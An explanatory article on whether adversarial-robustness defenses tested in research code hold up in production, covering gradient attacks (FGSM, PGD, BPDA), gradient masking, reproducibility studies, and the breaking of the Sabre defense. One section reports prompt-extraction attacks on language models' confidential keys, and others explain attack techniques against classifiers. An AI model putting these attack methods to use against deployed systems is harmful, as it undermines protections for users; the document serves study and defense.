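# Do defenses tested on research code carry over to production systems?

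## What a defense test shows and what it means for a defense to transfer

In software and AI security, a defense is a method for keeping a system working correctly under attack or for detecting misuse. Researchers usually test a new defense in a small program they write for a paper. The systems that need protection are larger, engineers keep changing them, and attackers can study a defense and try again.

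A company that screens photographs uploaded by its users might read a paper reporting that a new defense stops most attacks on an image classifier. Whether the company should rely on that defense depends on what the researchers ran and counted, and on how closely the company's system resembles theirs.

Research code is code that researchers write to produce or support a paper's results. Usually a few people write it, and they rarely maintain it once the paper is out. A paper's artifact is the code, data and instructions released with it. Production code runs a service or product that people depend on, and its owners maintain it for as long as it is in use. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published defenses, research code tends to be messier and less documented than production code but much smaller, since production code can span hundreds of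 thousands of lines. A defense transfers if the protection measured in the tested implementation holds in a deployed system.

### How researchers arrive at the number

The standard measurements come from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Researchers limit the change with a perturbation bound, ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original input and the changed one. Under one common distance measure, a bound of 8/255 means that no colour value in the image may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

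Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, for an ordinary accuracy of 95%. Researchers then attack those 950 images within the bound and fool the model on 350 of them. The model still classifies 600 of the 1,000 correctly, so its robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 350 out of 950, or about 37%, so a paper could truthfully report that this defense stops most attacks.

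In symbols, for a model f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and δ is the attacker's change. The minimum is the important part. An image counts only if no permitted change fools the model, and for a large network nobody can try them all. Researchers run an attack instead, which finds some of the harmful changes and misses others. So the 60% is a ceiling. If someone finds an attack next year that fools the model on 800 of the 950 images, robust accuracy drops to 15%, and the model has not changed at all. (Some defenses come with a mathematical proof, which gives a floor, but only for changes within the bound.)

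How hard the researchers tried to break their own defense therefore matters a great deal. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. The usual definition, quoted in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), also requires that the attack try to invalidate the specific robustness claims made for the defense. Running a fixed set of existing attacks and reporting the worst result does not meet that definition.

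### Three links between the paper and the company

Between the 60% in the paper and any protection at the company there are three links, and each can break while the others hold.

The code link holds if the code implements the defense the paper describes and the test measures what it should. One misplaced line can make an attack run against the wrong target, so the defense looks strong when it may not be. Such an error can also cause gradient masking, in which a defense or its code hides the gradient, the direction an attack would follow, so the attack fails even though the model is still vulnerable.

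The attacker link holds if the defense still works when someone tries harder to break it than its developers did. It can fail even when the code is flawless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

The system link holds if the result carries over to a larger system with other data, other components, running costs, and users who complain when a filter blocks harmless pictures. The company's classifier may receive blurry phone photographs, sit behind another model that crops them, and have a tenth of a second to answer. These differences don't make the paper wrong, but they mean that the researchers didn't measure how well the defense works in the company's system.

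These failures need different remedies, though people often describe them all by saying that a defense "doesn't work in practice". A bug can be fixed and the same test rerun. Debugging won't help a defense that a cleverer attack can beat, and a mismatch with the company's system only shows up in tests on that system.

### What changes in a deployment

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington had the unusual chance to attack deployed machine learning systems with full access to their internals. These systems had millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) concluded from this work that algorithmic defenses had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind those defenses.

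The first assumption that fails in production is the perturbation bound. Most work on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can alter individual pixels, but only slightly. In many of the systems that Evtimov and colleagues saw, the images came from a camera, so attackers could not alter the pixels directly. But they could make large changes to the image by putting a printed or projected object in front of the lens. The paper cites an experiment in which projected images of road signs, pedestrians and lane markers made an autonomous vehicle stop or veer out of its lane. A robust accuracy of 60% within ε gives no guarantee against attacks like these, which are not limited to changes within ε.

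Deployed models also rarely work alone. The vulnerabilities the team found were often in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it processed a kind of data their designers had never planned for. Making each model more accurate did not fix this.

Updating a model is also hard because downstream code often expects its outputs to follow a certain distribution. If a system stores those outputs, engineers have to run the old model alongside the new one until enough new data has accumulated, so a known weakness can persist for a long time. This is a drawback for defenses such as adversarial training, which require retraining the classifier. The team had better experience with leaving the model unchanged and placing separate defense algorithms around it, because engineers could patch those quickly.

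The pixel bound and the fixed benchmark concern the attacker link, and the chained models and slow updates concern the system link. A larger system can also help the defender. Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component, so a system that locks a user out after several suspicious inputs is better protected. They also noticed that physical adversarial objects on video worked in some frames and failed in others, which a defender could use as a warning sign. A defense might therefore do better in deployment than in its research test. It is hard to judge how often any of this happens, because the paper neither names the product nor counts the flaws, and its examples come mostly from computer vision.

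Other researchers have taken the point about unrealistic attackers further. Apruzzese and colleagues use the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) explains that they meant they could not identify anyone who had done so in a real attack. For network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for break-ins, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can neither see a deployed model's gradients nor query the detector. Most defenses against gradient attacks would then take substantial resources to address a rare problem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds cases where existing techniques from outside machine learning would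 largely have contained the risk.

This is probably sound advice for the photograph company about what to do first, since limits on uploads and checks on new accounts are cheap. Gradient-based tests are still useful, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker without gradients can try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This search is otherwise much like a gradient attack, but it generally takes many more queries. A gradient attack in the laboratory can therefore stand in for a slower attacker outside it, and a defense that fails against the gradient attack should not be trusted to stop the slower attacker.

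### How common laboratory-only testing is

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tried to count how often security papers leave the system link untested. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, they examined 30 papers from four leading security conferences. All 30 use machine learning for a security task such as spotting malware, so in many of them the learned model is itself the defense. Two reviewers read each paper and looked for ten pitfalls, including "lab-only evaluation", where researchers test a system only in a laboratory and don't discuss its practical limitations.

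*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), the later version of the study by Arp, Quiring and colleagues, found the pitfall of lab-only evaluation fully present in 14 of 30 papers (47%) and at least partly present in more than half. A paper was not counted if its authors had narrowed their claims to fit the setting, so the figure measures overstated claims more than laboratory work as such. The team hand-picked the 30 papers as representative, which leaves some room for bias. Still, 49 of the papers' authors answered a survey, and 92% of them agreed that lab-only evaluation is frequent in security papers.

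Kitsune is an intrusion detector made of a collection of neural networks. Its developers released 119 minutes of traffic from a network of three PCs and nine smart devices, including a simulated outbreak of the Mirai malware. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune on this recording with a simple rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count leaves its normal range. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Counting packets was enough because the simulated attack was so conspicuous and the normal traffic was so quiet once the attack began. Arp and colleagues did not claim that the rule would catch Mirai on real networks. But because such a simple rule can beat Kitsune on this recording, a company can learn little from the test about how Kitsune would do on a busy network.

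Test data can also mislead in less obvious ways. DREBIN, a detector for Android malware, caught 96.4% of malicious apps when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When Arp and colleagues took both kinds from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The address of the Google Play store was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Attacks are also usually much rarer in real use than in test data, so false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms.

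Their other pitfalls concern the remaining links. The reviewers found full cases of data snooping in 57% of the papers. In data snooping, a model learns from information it would not have in practice, such as parts of the test set. This is a fault in the test itself and belongs to the code link. The pitfall that concerns the attacker link is an inappropriate threat model, meaning that the researchers did not consider attacks on the learned model. It was fully present in 17% of the papers and at least partly present in more than half.

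Language models bring a new version of the system problem, because the deployed model may differ from the tested one even when both have the same name. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. In 34 of them, they found certain or likely cases of overgeneralizing from tested models to untested ones. They also compared model versions by giving each a secret key with instructions to keep it confidential, then making 1,000 attempts of 16 kinds to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on a later one.

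Compression, which companies use to run models on cheaper hardware, had less predictable effects. When the open model CodeLlama 7b was compressed from full precision to 8 bits, the attack success rate rose from 19.39% to 63.27% in one supplier's copies but fell slightly, from 18.21% to 14.29%, in another's. These are old models, so a company should not estimate its own risk from these results, and it should find out exactly which version the researchers tested.

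### Too few defenses, or too little engineering

The field may reward the wrong work, which could explain why so many results are hard to use. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses. Among papers from security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by about two to one. Zhang blames incentives. An attack paper needs to show only one failure of one version of one model, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to hold across models, datasets and adaptive attackers without making the system slower or less accurate. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) similarly argues that the community judges defenses more strictly than attacks.

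The counts are weak evidence at best. They record what reviewers chose to cite, as Zhang acknowledges, and single reviews strongly affect the totals. One review on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while one on provable robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. The double standard is real, but part of it benefits the company. A defense that has only been tested against weak attacks is of little use to anyone who depends on it, and strict reviewing is how the field tests the attacker link. The complaint about lax standards for attacks may be more useful than the one about strict standards for defenses.

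Zhang also discusses a rival view, which concerns the system link. On this view, enough defenses already exist, and the bottleneck is turning them into something an organization can run. Defenses add delay or cost, reduce accuracy, or require changes to hardware and workflows. For instance, protecting a chip against attackers who measure its physical emissions may mean redesigning the chip, which a typical academic paper cannot deliver.

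Appel (2025) reviewed the literature in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* and found that research concentrates on single models while practitioners run whole pipelines, and that research results often fail to reach practitioners. In one interview study she cites, almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attack types the interviewers mentioned.

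Zhang concedes that the bottleneck is partly translation and widens the proposal to include deployment engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. Against the rival view, Zhang argues that defenses kept as private engineering practice add nothing to a shared understanding of what works. That seems right. Another firm may already run a version of the defense at scale and know exactly where it fails, but unless that firm publishes its results, the photograph company has only the paper's 60% figure and whatever tests it can run itself.

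## How research repositories and company repositories compare

The photograph company would probably start its own tests with the paper's artifact. In the common picture of research code, its engineers will download something small, messy and undocumented and have to fit it into a large, orderly, documented system. Missing instructions slow engineers down, but they don't make a result false, as a coding error can. Size matters mostly to the engineer or AI agent who has to change the code later.

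Several researchers have measured some features of research repositories or company repositories, but each studied only one kind. They also used different tools and samples, so any comparison between the two kinds is indirect.

### Running the code of 298 papers

For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues spent an estimated eight person-years testing whether published security code works. They collected 744 papers that train a machine learning model, published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They found code for 298 of the papers (40%) and tried to run all of it.

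For each artifact, a team member followed the README, the file that usually explains how to install and run the code. If the code failed, they spent up to an hour on setup and debugging. If an artifact came without a trained model, the team trained one for at most ten hours. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. A second person reviewed each outcome, and the team kept the more favourable one.

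Even so, 56% of the artifacts did not run, and only 28% worked straight away. About 20% ran and gave the published results, and 4% ran but gave different ones. The others that ran lacked files, settings or outputs that the team needed for a comparison. The team reproduced the results of roughly 8% of all 744 papers.

Later papers give different figures for the share of artifacts that ran. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) gives 44%, while *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) gives 46%. The original paper gives 44%, except in one sentence that gives 42%. Its counts for each conference could explain the discrepancy between the later papers. They add up to 166 artifacts that did not run, which leaves 132 of 298, or 44%, but they also add up to 136 that did run, or 46%. At each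 of the four conferences, the categories add up to one more than the number of artifacts, so the paper probably counted a few twice. The better figure is 44%, though the difference is not important.

The failures were fairly mundane, and the most common involved software packages. An artifact would rely on a library without naming the version, and the current version no longer worked with the artifact. Some repositories from as late as 2022 used an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that the standard installer no longer offered. Other artifacts called functions in files that had never been uploaded. One had more than 70 files and no instructions, and all the code in its main file was disabled. Another needed a $1,000 oscilloscope to collect its data.

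Much of this comes from a lack of upkeep. A script that worked on its author's computer in 2018 can stop working by 2022 because the libraries it depends on have changed. So the 56% is not the share of false results. Some artifacts were demonstrations or tools that were never meant to reproduce a paper's tables. One that supported a claim about faster performance only printed "DONE!".

Conferences have tried to improve matters with artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check the code that authors submit and award badges to papers whose code is available, runs, or reproduces the results. USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, introduced it in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change after that year in the share of papers releasing code across the four conferences. At USENIX, artifacts that had gone through evaluation did seem to work more often, but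 there were too few for a statistical test. (Keita and Homan cite the study as showing no improvement in whether artifacts work, which goes further than the original. Its test covered only whether code was available.)

Badges also go out of date. When Olszewski and colleagues followed the official instructions for 19 papers with badges from 2022, they agreed with the committee on 15. Most of the disagreements came from packages that had changed or data that only the committee had permission to use.

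### Code that runs may still test the wrong thing

Even if the company's engineers get the artifact to run, the code may not implement the defense correctly. Olszewski and colleagues note that their study did not check whether implementations were correct, and that errors in the code carry over into any rerun.

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, tried to measure this gap with an August 2026 audit of papers in which language models reproduce or check known software vulnerabilities. Of 104 such papers, 59 had a publicly reachable artifact, and Chen ran a sample of 18. Ten completed their declared workflow on a clean machine with no changes. One more did so after Chen installed missing packages, and the other seven failed both times. The success rate before repairs was 56%, compared with 44% in the older study, but the difference may be chance because a standard confidence interval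 for a sample of 18 runs from roughly 34% to 75%.

Chen then examined one benchmark more closely. It has 102 cases, each with a script that should trigger a particular vulnerability, identified by its number in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. In 58 cases, the CVE number in the script did not match the one on the case's folder. Sometimes the script attacked a different flaw from the one listed on the folder, so the mismatch was more than a labelling mistake.

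A script that triggers a flaw should stop working once the flaw is fixed. Chen reran 30 cases that had signalled success, this time against the repaired software, and 20 signalled success again. In one of these, the script was supposed to exploit a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a malformed message. Instead, it called a function with an empty argument, which crashes the repaired version too. The program crashed as expected, and the script reported success without triggering the flaw.

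Chen also fed harmless input to 19 of the scripts, and seven still reported an attack. Scripts also missed successful attacks. For a well-known flaw in the Log4j logging library, the attack worked, but the script reported failure because it looked for a file that nothing had created. Only two cases had passed every check, although Chen had not yet finished all the checks.

Chen calls these results exploratory, and they come from a single benchmark, so they don't show that two thirds of security research code tests the wrong thing. The method is more useful than the percentage, because a company can apply the same idea to a defense by running the paper's attack on the model with the defense removed. If the attack also fails on the undefended model, its failure against the defended one is no evidence that the defense works.

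Keita and Homan also point out that artifact evaluation can show that code is able to produce results, but not that it produced the particular numbers in the paper. An author could run an experiment many times and report the best run. They want conferences to require a signed record, made by software outside the author's control, that ties each published number to an actual run. Keita and Homan have built such a tool, so they have an interest in the proposal. The record would make invented numbers harder to publish, but it would not have caught the OpenSSL script, because that script was actually run.

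### Most research code has a README and few tests

The claim that research code is undocumented is easier to check, since a program can search for documentation files. In *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) ran such a search on repositories linked in papers at three major machine learning conferences. Their 2024 samples contained 1,008 repositories from ICML, 898 from ICLR and 1,568 from NeurIPS.

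Of the ICML 2024 repositories, 95% had a README, but far fewer had the other files that help a stranger run the code. Only 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the packages a Python project needs, although a single command creates either of them. About a quarter could be installed as a package. The 39.2% figure is a slight undercount of repositories that list their dependencies, since packaging files can also contain this information, but it is consistent with the package problems that Olszewski and colleagues ran into.

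In the older security sample, 57% of artifacts had a README with instructions and a description of the necessary software environment. The rest were more often incomplete than nearly empty, as 30% of artifacts had a README that lacked clear instructions or a description of what to install, and 13% had one with only a title.

An automated test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as intended, and engineers typically rerun their tests after every change. Wolter and Veeramacheneni searched for test folders, testing tools and automated workflows, and found few of them at all three conferences.

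They also give the reasons against demanding more testing. Training a neural network is slow and expensive, its outcome is partly random, and there is often no single correct output to compare with. Research groups also compete to publish first, and skipping tests saves time. These are reasonable grounds for leaving a full training run untested, but they are much weaker for the small functions around the model, such as the one that checks whether an attacker's change stays within ε. A test of that function would take a fraction of a second, and an error in it could invalidate a robustness result.

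Habit and training probably play a part too. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 57 researchers at the University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa for *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming*. Thirty-three had never been trained to write readable code, and 28 never used automated tools to check code quality. Their most common complaint about other people's code was a lack of comments, though commenting was the practice they most often reported using themselves. Only six had a background in computer science, so the survey is better evidence about scientists in general than about people who build defenses.

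### What 4,225 company repositories contain

Company code is harder to study because companies rarely let outsiders see it. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a collection of proprietary repositories that software companies contributed under contract, and gives statistics on 4,225 of them.

Fermatix AI, the company behind the collection, sells access to it and owes contributors a per-line royalty on each sale, so it has a commercial reason to present the collection as large and realistic. It found many of the contributors through its business contacts as a software contractor. Web and mobile code dominates the collection, and PHP and JavaScript, two languages common in websites, make up 68% of all lines. Python is the main language in only 10.9% of the repositories, whereas about 90% of the research repositories at the machine learning conferences contain it. The collection may therefore be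 more like the code for the photograph company's website than the code for its image classifier.

The median repository has 14,157 lines, counting comments and blank lines. The mean is 197,024, because a few very large repositories pull it up. Only 7.6% have more than 500,000 lines, and 13.9% have fewer than 1,000. The totals also depend on which repositories are in the catalogue and how one counts lines. Savenkov classes 3.3% of the lines in the set of 4,225 repositories as machine-generated, but the share is 18.3% in a slightly larger version with 4,687 repositories.

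Savenkov's tool found no automated tests in 73.7% of the repositories. It labeled another 10% "comprehensive", which required only ten test files or three test folders. The tool looked for files without running anything, so it may have missed tests that a company keeps elsewhere, and it did not measure the quality of the tests it found.

The repositories also had little documentation. The tool found a README of more than 200 characters in 50.8% of them. Only 2% had what Savenkov calls comprehensive documentation, meaning such a README plus setup instructions, usage notes and supporting documents. In the median repository, fewer than 4% of functions had a comment describing what they do.

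Fermatix's reviewers were supposed to reject coursework, tutorials and anything below the standard of a mid-level professional developer, so its sample should, if anything, look better than company code in general. How much better is unclear, because the reasons Savenkov lists account for only about 830 of the 1,837 rejections in the first round of collection, and most of those 830 were for having too little original code.

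A more likely explanation is that companies can manage without some of these files. A new employee can ask a colleague, and the instructions may be in an internal wiki. Savenkov suggests that commercial code often lacks the documentation a public project needs but still includes the tools to keep a service running. The collection gives this some support, since just over half of the repositories have logging or other monitoring, and 30.7% have at least a basic automated pipeline for checking or releasing changes. These figures are not high either, but a researcher who runs an experiment once has little reason to set up monitoring or a pipeline.

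### The two sides next to each other

| | Research repositories | Company repositories (Savenkov) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | No comparable line count | Median 14,157 lines, mean 197,024; 7.6% above 500,000 |
| Tests | Uncommon at three machine learning conferences (Wolter and Veeramacheneni) | None in 73.7%; "comprehensive" in 10% |
| README | Present in 95% at ICML 2024 (Wolter and Veeramacheneni); with instructions and environment in 57% of security artifacts (Olszewski and colleagues) | More than 200 characters in 50.8% |
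| Help with setup | List of required packages in 39.2% at ICML 2024 (Wolter and Veeramacheneni) | Configuration for containers, which bundle code with its packages, in 36.6% |
| Does it run? | 44% ran and about 20% gave the published results (Olszewski and colleagues); 10 of 18 completed their workflow (Chen) | Not measured |

Research repositories seem to be better documented than company repositories, at least in their READMEs, contrary to the common picture. Wolter and Veeramacheneni's 95% counts any README, while Savenkov's 50.8% for company repositories leaves out very short ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The security sample is a closer match, and 87% of its READMEs had something in them besides a title, which is still well above the company figure. This is perhaps unsurprising, since researchers publish their code for strangers and conferences ask them to explain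 it.

Researchers rarely include tests, and neither do most of the companies in this collection, so the claim that companies test their code and researchers don't also gets little support. A minority of the company repositories are well tested, and these may well include the systems that protect millions of users, but Savenkov's breakdown of the figures doesn't show whether they do.

Size is the difference between research and production code that is most likely to be real, though only for some company code. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that production code can span hundreds of thousands of lines, which fits the largest tenth of the collection, where repositories have at least about 337,000 lines. Half of the company repositories have fewer than about 14,000 lines, a plausible size for a research project. But a repository is often only one piece of a system. Savenkov notes that large web backends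 come with many smaller JavaScript components, so an engineer who changes one small repository may still have to understand several others.

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Olszewski and colleagues measured whether a stranger could get research code running within about an hour, and nobody in these studies tried that with company code. Company code presumably runs on the company's own machines, since people depend on it, but the research code presumably ran on its author's machine too. A stranger might do no better with company code than with research code, because half of the company repositories have no README, and passwords and internal addresses were deliberately removed from the released copies.

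A fairer comparison would not be very difficult. Savenkov's measuring tool is public, and so is the list of repositories that Olszewski and colleagues tested. Running the tool on that list would give line counts, test files and README lengths for both sets of repositories under the same definitions, though it would still compare security research with mostly web code.

### What surrounds the code

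Counts of files and lines also don't show what the code connects to. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), at Google, argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that only a small fraction of a real machine learning system is machine learning code. The rest collects and checks data, prepares it for the model, manages the computers, delivers the predictions and monitors the results. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects general-purpose packages to the rest of the system.

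The 5% figure was an illustration from experience, not a measurement, and it is now more than a decade old. It fits with the flaws that Evtimov and colleagues later found in the code between deployed models. For the photograph company, the figure means that a defense artifact corresponds to a small part of the system the defense is meant to protect. In the artifact, a short script loads a fixed set of clean images and passes them to the model. The company's system has other code that receives the uploads, crops them, queues them and acts on the model's output, and engineers have to make the defense work with all of it.

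Research code that is harmless in one setting can also become a security problem in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) examined this in 1,388 artifacts published between 2023 and 2025 at the same four security conferences. Scanning tools that inspect code without running it produced 132,431 warnings. One tool reported possible weaknesses in the artifact's own code for 1,001 artifacts, about 72%.

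Most of these warnings probably don't matter. Rani reviewed 250 of them by hand, five from each of the 50 most widespread types, and judged 138 to be false alarms. The other 112 were relevant to security, but 102 of them gave an attacker no clear way to reach the weak spot when the artifact was used normally. The remaining ten gave an attacker a plausible route if someone reused the code. The sample covers only the most widespread types of warning, so ten in 250 is not an estimate for all 132,431. There is also no matching figure for company code, so the study cannot show that research code is less secure.

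One of the ten was a tool that identifies which version of a program is running on another computer. It takes the computer's address from the user and pastes it into an operating system command. This was safe in the experiment because the researchers supplied the addresses themselves. If a company put the same tool behind a web page, a visitor could type an address followed by a command of their own, and the company's server would run that command too.

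Another case involved pickle, a Python format for saving data. Loading a pickle file can run any code its creator put in it. Rani found two tools that save intermediate results with pickle so that they don't have to repeat slow work. One of them looks for a saved file next to the file it analyses and loads it before checking that it is genuine. Research groups routinely exchange files of this kind, so an attacker could publish a normal-looking benchmark with a malicious saved file beside it. The other tool has the same weakness in theory, but in normal use it only writes such files and never reads one from outside.

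A scanner gives both tools the same warning. To tell them apart, someone has to trace where each tool's input files come from, and the answer can change when the code is used in another system. Of the study's artifacts on GitHub, 71% had been forked (copied by another user) at least once. If the photograph company forks a repository, its engineers will have to trace the inputs again for their own system, where strangers supply the files.

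## SABRE: a defense whose measured strength came from a coding error

A fault in a robustness test is harder to notice than a missing package, because the program runs to the end and prints a good result. Sabre, a defense for image classifiers, is a well-documented example. Diallo and Patras (2024), in *Sabre*, proposed filtering and reconstructing each image before the classifier receives it, to remove an attacker's changes. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, then reported that changing one line of the test code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

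That line affected how the test attack calculated which way to change an image. An example with a single pixel shows why this matters.

### How a gradient attack works and how rounding stops it

A gradient attack relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss and how quickly the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this information once. It moves every pixel by the full permitted amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss L:

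x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step goes beyond the permitted bound, the operation Π moves the image back inside it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

(Despite its name, this version climbs the loss. A version that aims for a particular wrong answer descends the loss for that answer instead.)

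Suppose an image has one pixel, with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A model labels it "light" if the brightness is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The pixel starts at 0.42, so the right answer is "dark", and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM moves the pixel to 0.52 in one step, and the model wrongly labels it "light". PGD moves it in steps of 0.02, through 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48, and succeeds at 0.50.

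Now add a defense that rounds the pixel to one decimal place, so that the model receives 0.4. If the attack nudges the pixel from 0.42 to 0.421, the model still receives 0.4 and the loss stays the same. The derivative of rounding is therefore zero at this point, as it is everywhere except at the jumps between one rounded value and the next. The gradient of the whole program is the product of the derivatives of its parts. With r for the rounding step:

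dL/dx = L′(r(x)) · r′(x) = L′(0.4) · 0 = 0

The gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD never changes the pixel. After a thousand steps the pixel is still at 0.42, and the test counts the model as robust.

Rounding makes this model easier to fool. The pixel rounds to 0.5 once it reaches 0.46, which changes the model's answer, so the attacker needs to change the pixel by only 0.04 instead of 0.08. Gradient masking makes the model look harder to fool in the test.

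Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2018, gets around the problem. The program still rounds the pixel when it calculates the model's answer. When it calculates the gradient, it uses 1 as the derivative of rounding, as if the step passed the pixel through unchanged. This approximation is reasonable because a rounded value is close to the original. The gradient is now positive, and PGD moves to 0.44 and then to 0.46, where it succeeds.

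The same thing happens with full-sized models. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) rebuilt defensive distillation, an older defense that trains a classifier so that its final outputs are pushed to extremes, which makes the gradients numerically unusable. Under a PGD attack, the classifier's robust accuracy was 95% on 100 images of handwritten digits. When the team calculated gradients from the raw scores just before the final step, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

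### Two results that could not be right

Sabre's paper contained signs of gradient masking that a reader could spot without looking at the code. In one table, accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy, and a higher measured value means the attack did worse than no attack at all.

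Diallo and Patras replied that the defense removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. That might explain why accuracy rose under attack, but the result is still not a valid measure of robustness. As Carlini points out, an "attack" that returned each image unchanged would have been stronger than the attacks in the paper.

The other sign was the paper's graph of results on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It showed an accuracy of over 60% when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that limit can turn any image into a uniform grey square, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from middle grey. A classifier that receives the same grey square every time can only guess among ten digits, so its accuracy can be at most about 10%. This ceiling applies to every model and defense, so a higher figure means that the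 test attack missed changes that would have fooled the model.

Carlini found an even odder claim in a paper from the previous year's IEEE S&P. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

The reviewers at both conferences could have caught these errors with arithmetic. Carlini guesses that people outside the specialty don't realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples, and so are not suspicious enough of a strong result. He also says the reviewers, who are volunteers, may have been overworked. The field did have guidelines for testing defenses, but according to Pintor and colleagues, researchers later found faulty evaluations in 13 defenses published after those guidelines came out.

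### Four versions of the code

Carlini's first correction removed a BPDA wrapper, which is code that replaces the true gradient with an approximate one. In Diallo and Patras's released code, the wrapper enclosed Sabre's whole image transformation. BPDA helps when a step has no useful gradient, but it also discards any useful gradient the step does have.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that a transformation inverts the image, so that a pixel of brightness x becomes 1 − x. The true derivative is −1, but BPDA replaces it with 1, so the attack moves in the wrong direction at every step. Sabre's wrapper likewise made the attack ignore what the transformation did to each pixel, though that transformation was not an inversion. Removing the wrapper let the attack use the true gradient, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

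Diallo and Patras replied that their release had been incomplete and published a second version of the code. This version rounded the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. The rounding masked the gradient, as in the one-pixel example, and this time the test did not use BPDA, which it needed to get past the rounding. Carlini again changed one line, wrapping only the rounding step in BPDA. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that robust accuracy then fell below baseline levels, so the defense no longer brought any benefit.

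Carlini printed this change in full, and the surrounding code shows how the rounding depended on the attacker's bound. For a bound of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST, the formula rounds to whole numbers, so every pixel becomes black or white. This may give some real protection, since a black pixel that an attacker brightens to 0.3 goes back to black.

Colour photographs, by contrast, contain many intermediate pixel values. For a bound of 8/255, or about 0.03, the formula rounds these values to one decimal place. If they are spread evenly, an attacker can push about 63% of them over a rounding boundary. Each of those then changes by 0.1, more than three times the bound. Rounding can therefore enlarge an attack on photographs while hiding the gradient that would help find it.

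Diallo and Patras replied to the second correction that this version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Over six weeks, Carlini asked the conference's program chairs for help and wrote to Diallo and Patras six times requesting the code or a description of the change. He had received neither when he published his findings on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference.

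The third version arrived in late May and changed about 300 lines. Carlini disabled one line during the attack, which brought robust accuracy back to 0%. An attacker may skip any step that hinders the search for a harmful image, as long as the image also fools the complete defense. The July revision of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* also covers a fourth version of the code, which Carlini defeated with another small correction.

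The impossible results were in Diallo and Patras's paper itself, so the original test was faulty whichever version of the code produced them. They may well be right that the public code differed from the code behind the paper. Researchers often tidy up code before releasing it, and Carlini accepts that this can introduce bugs.

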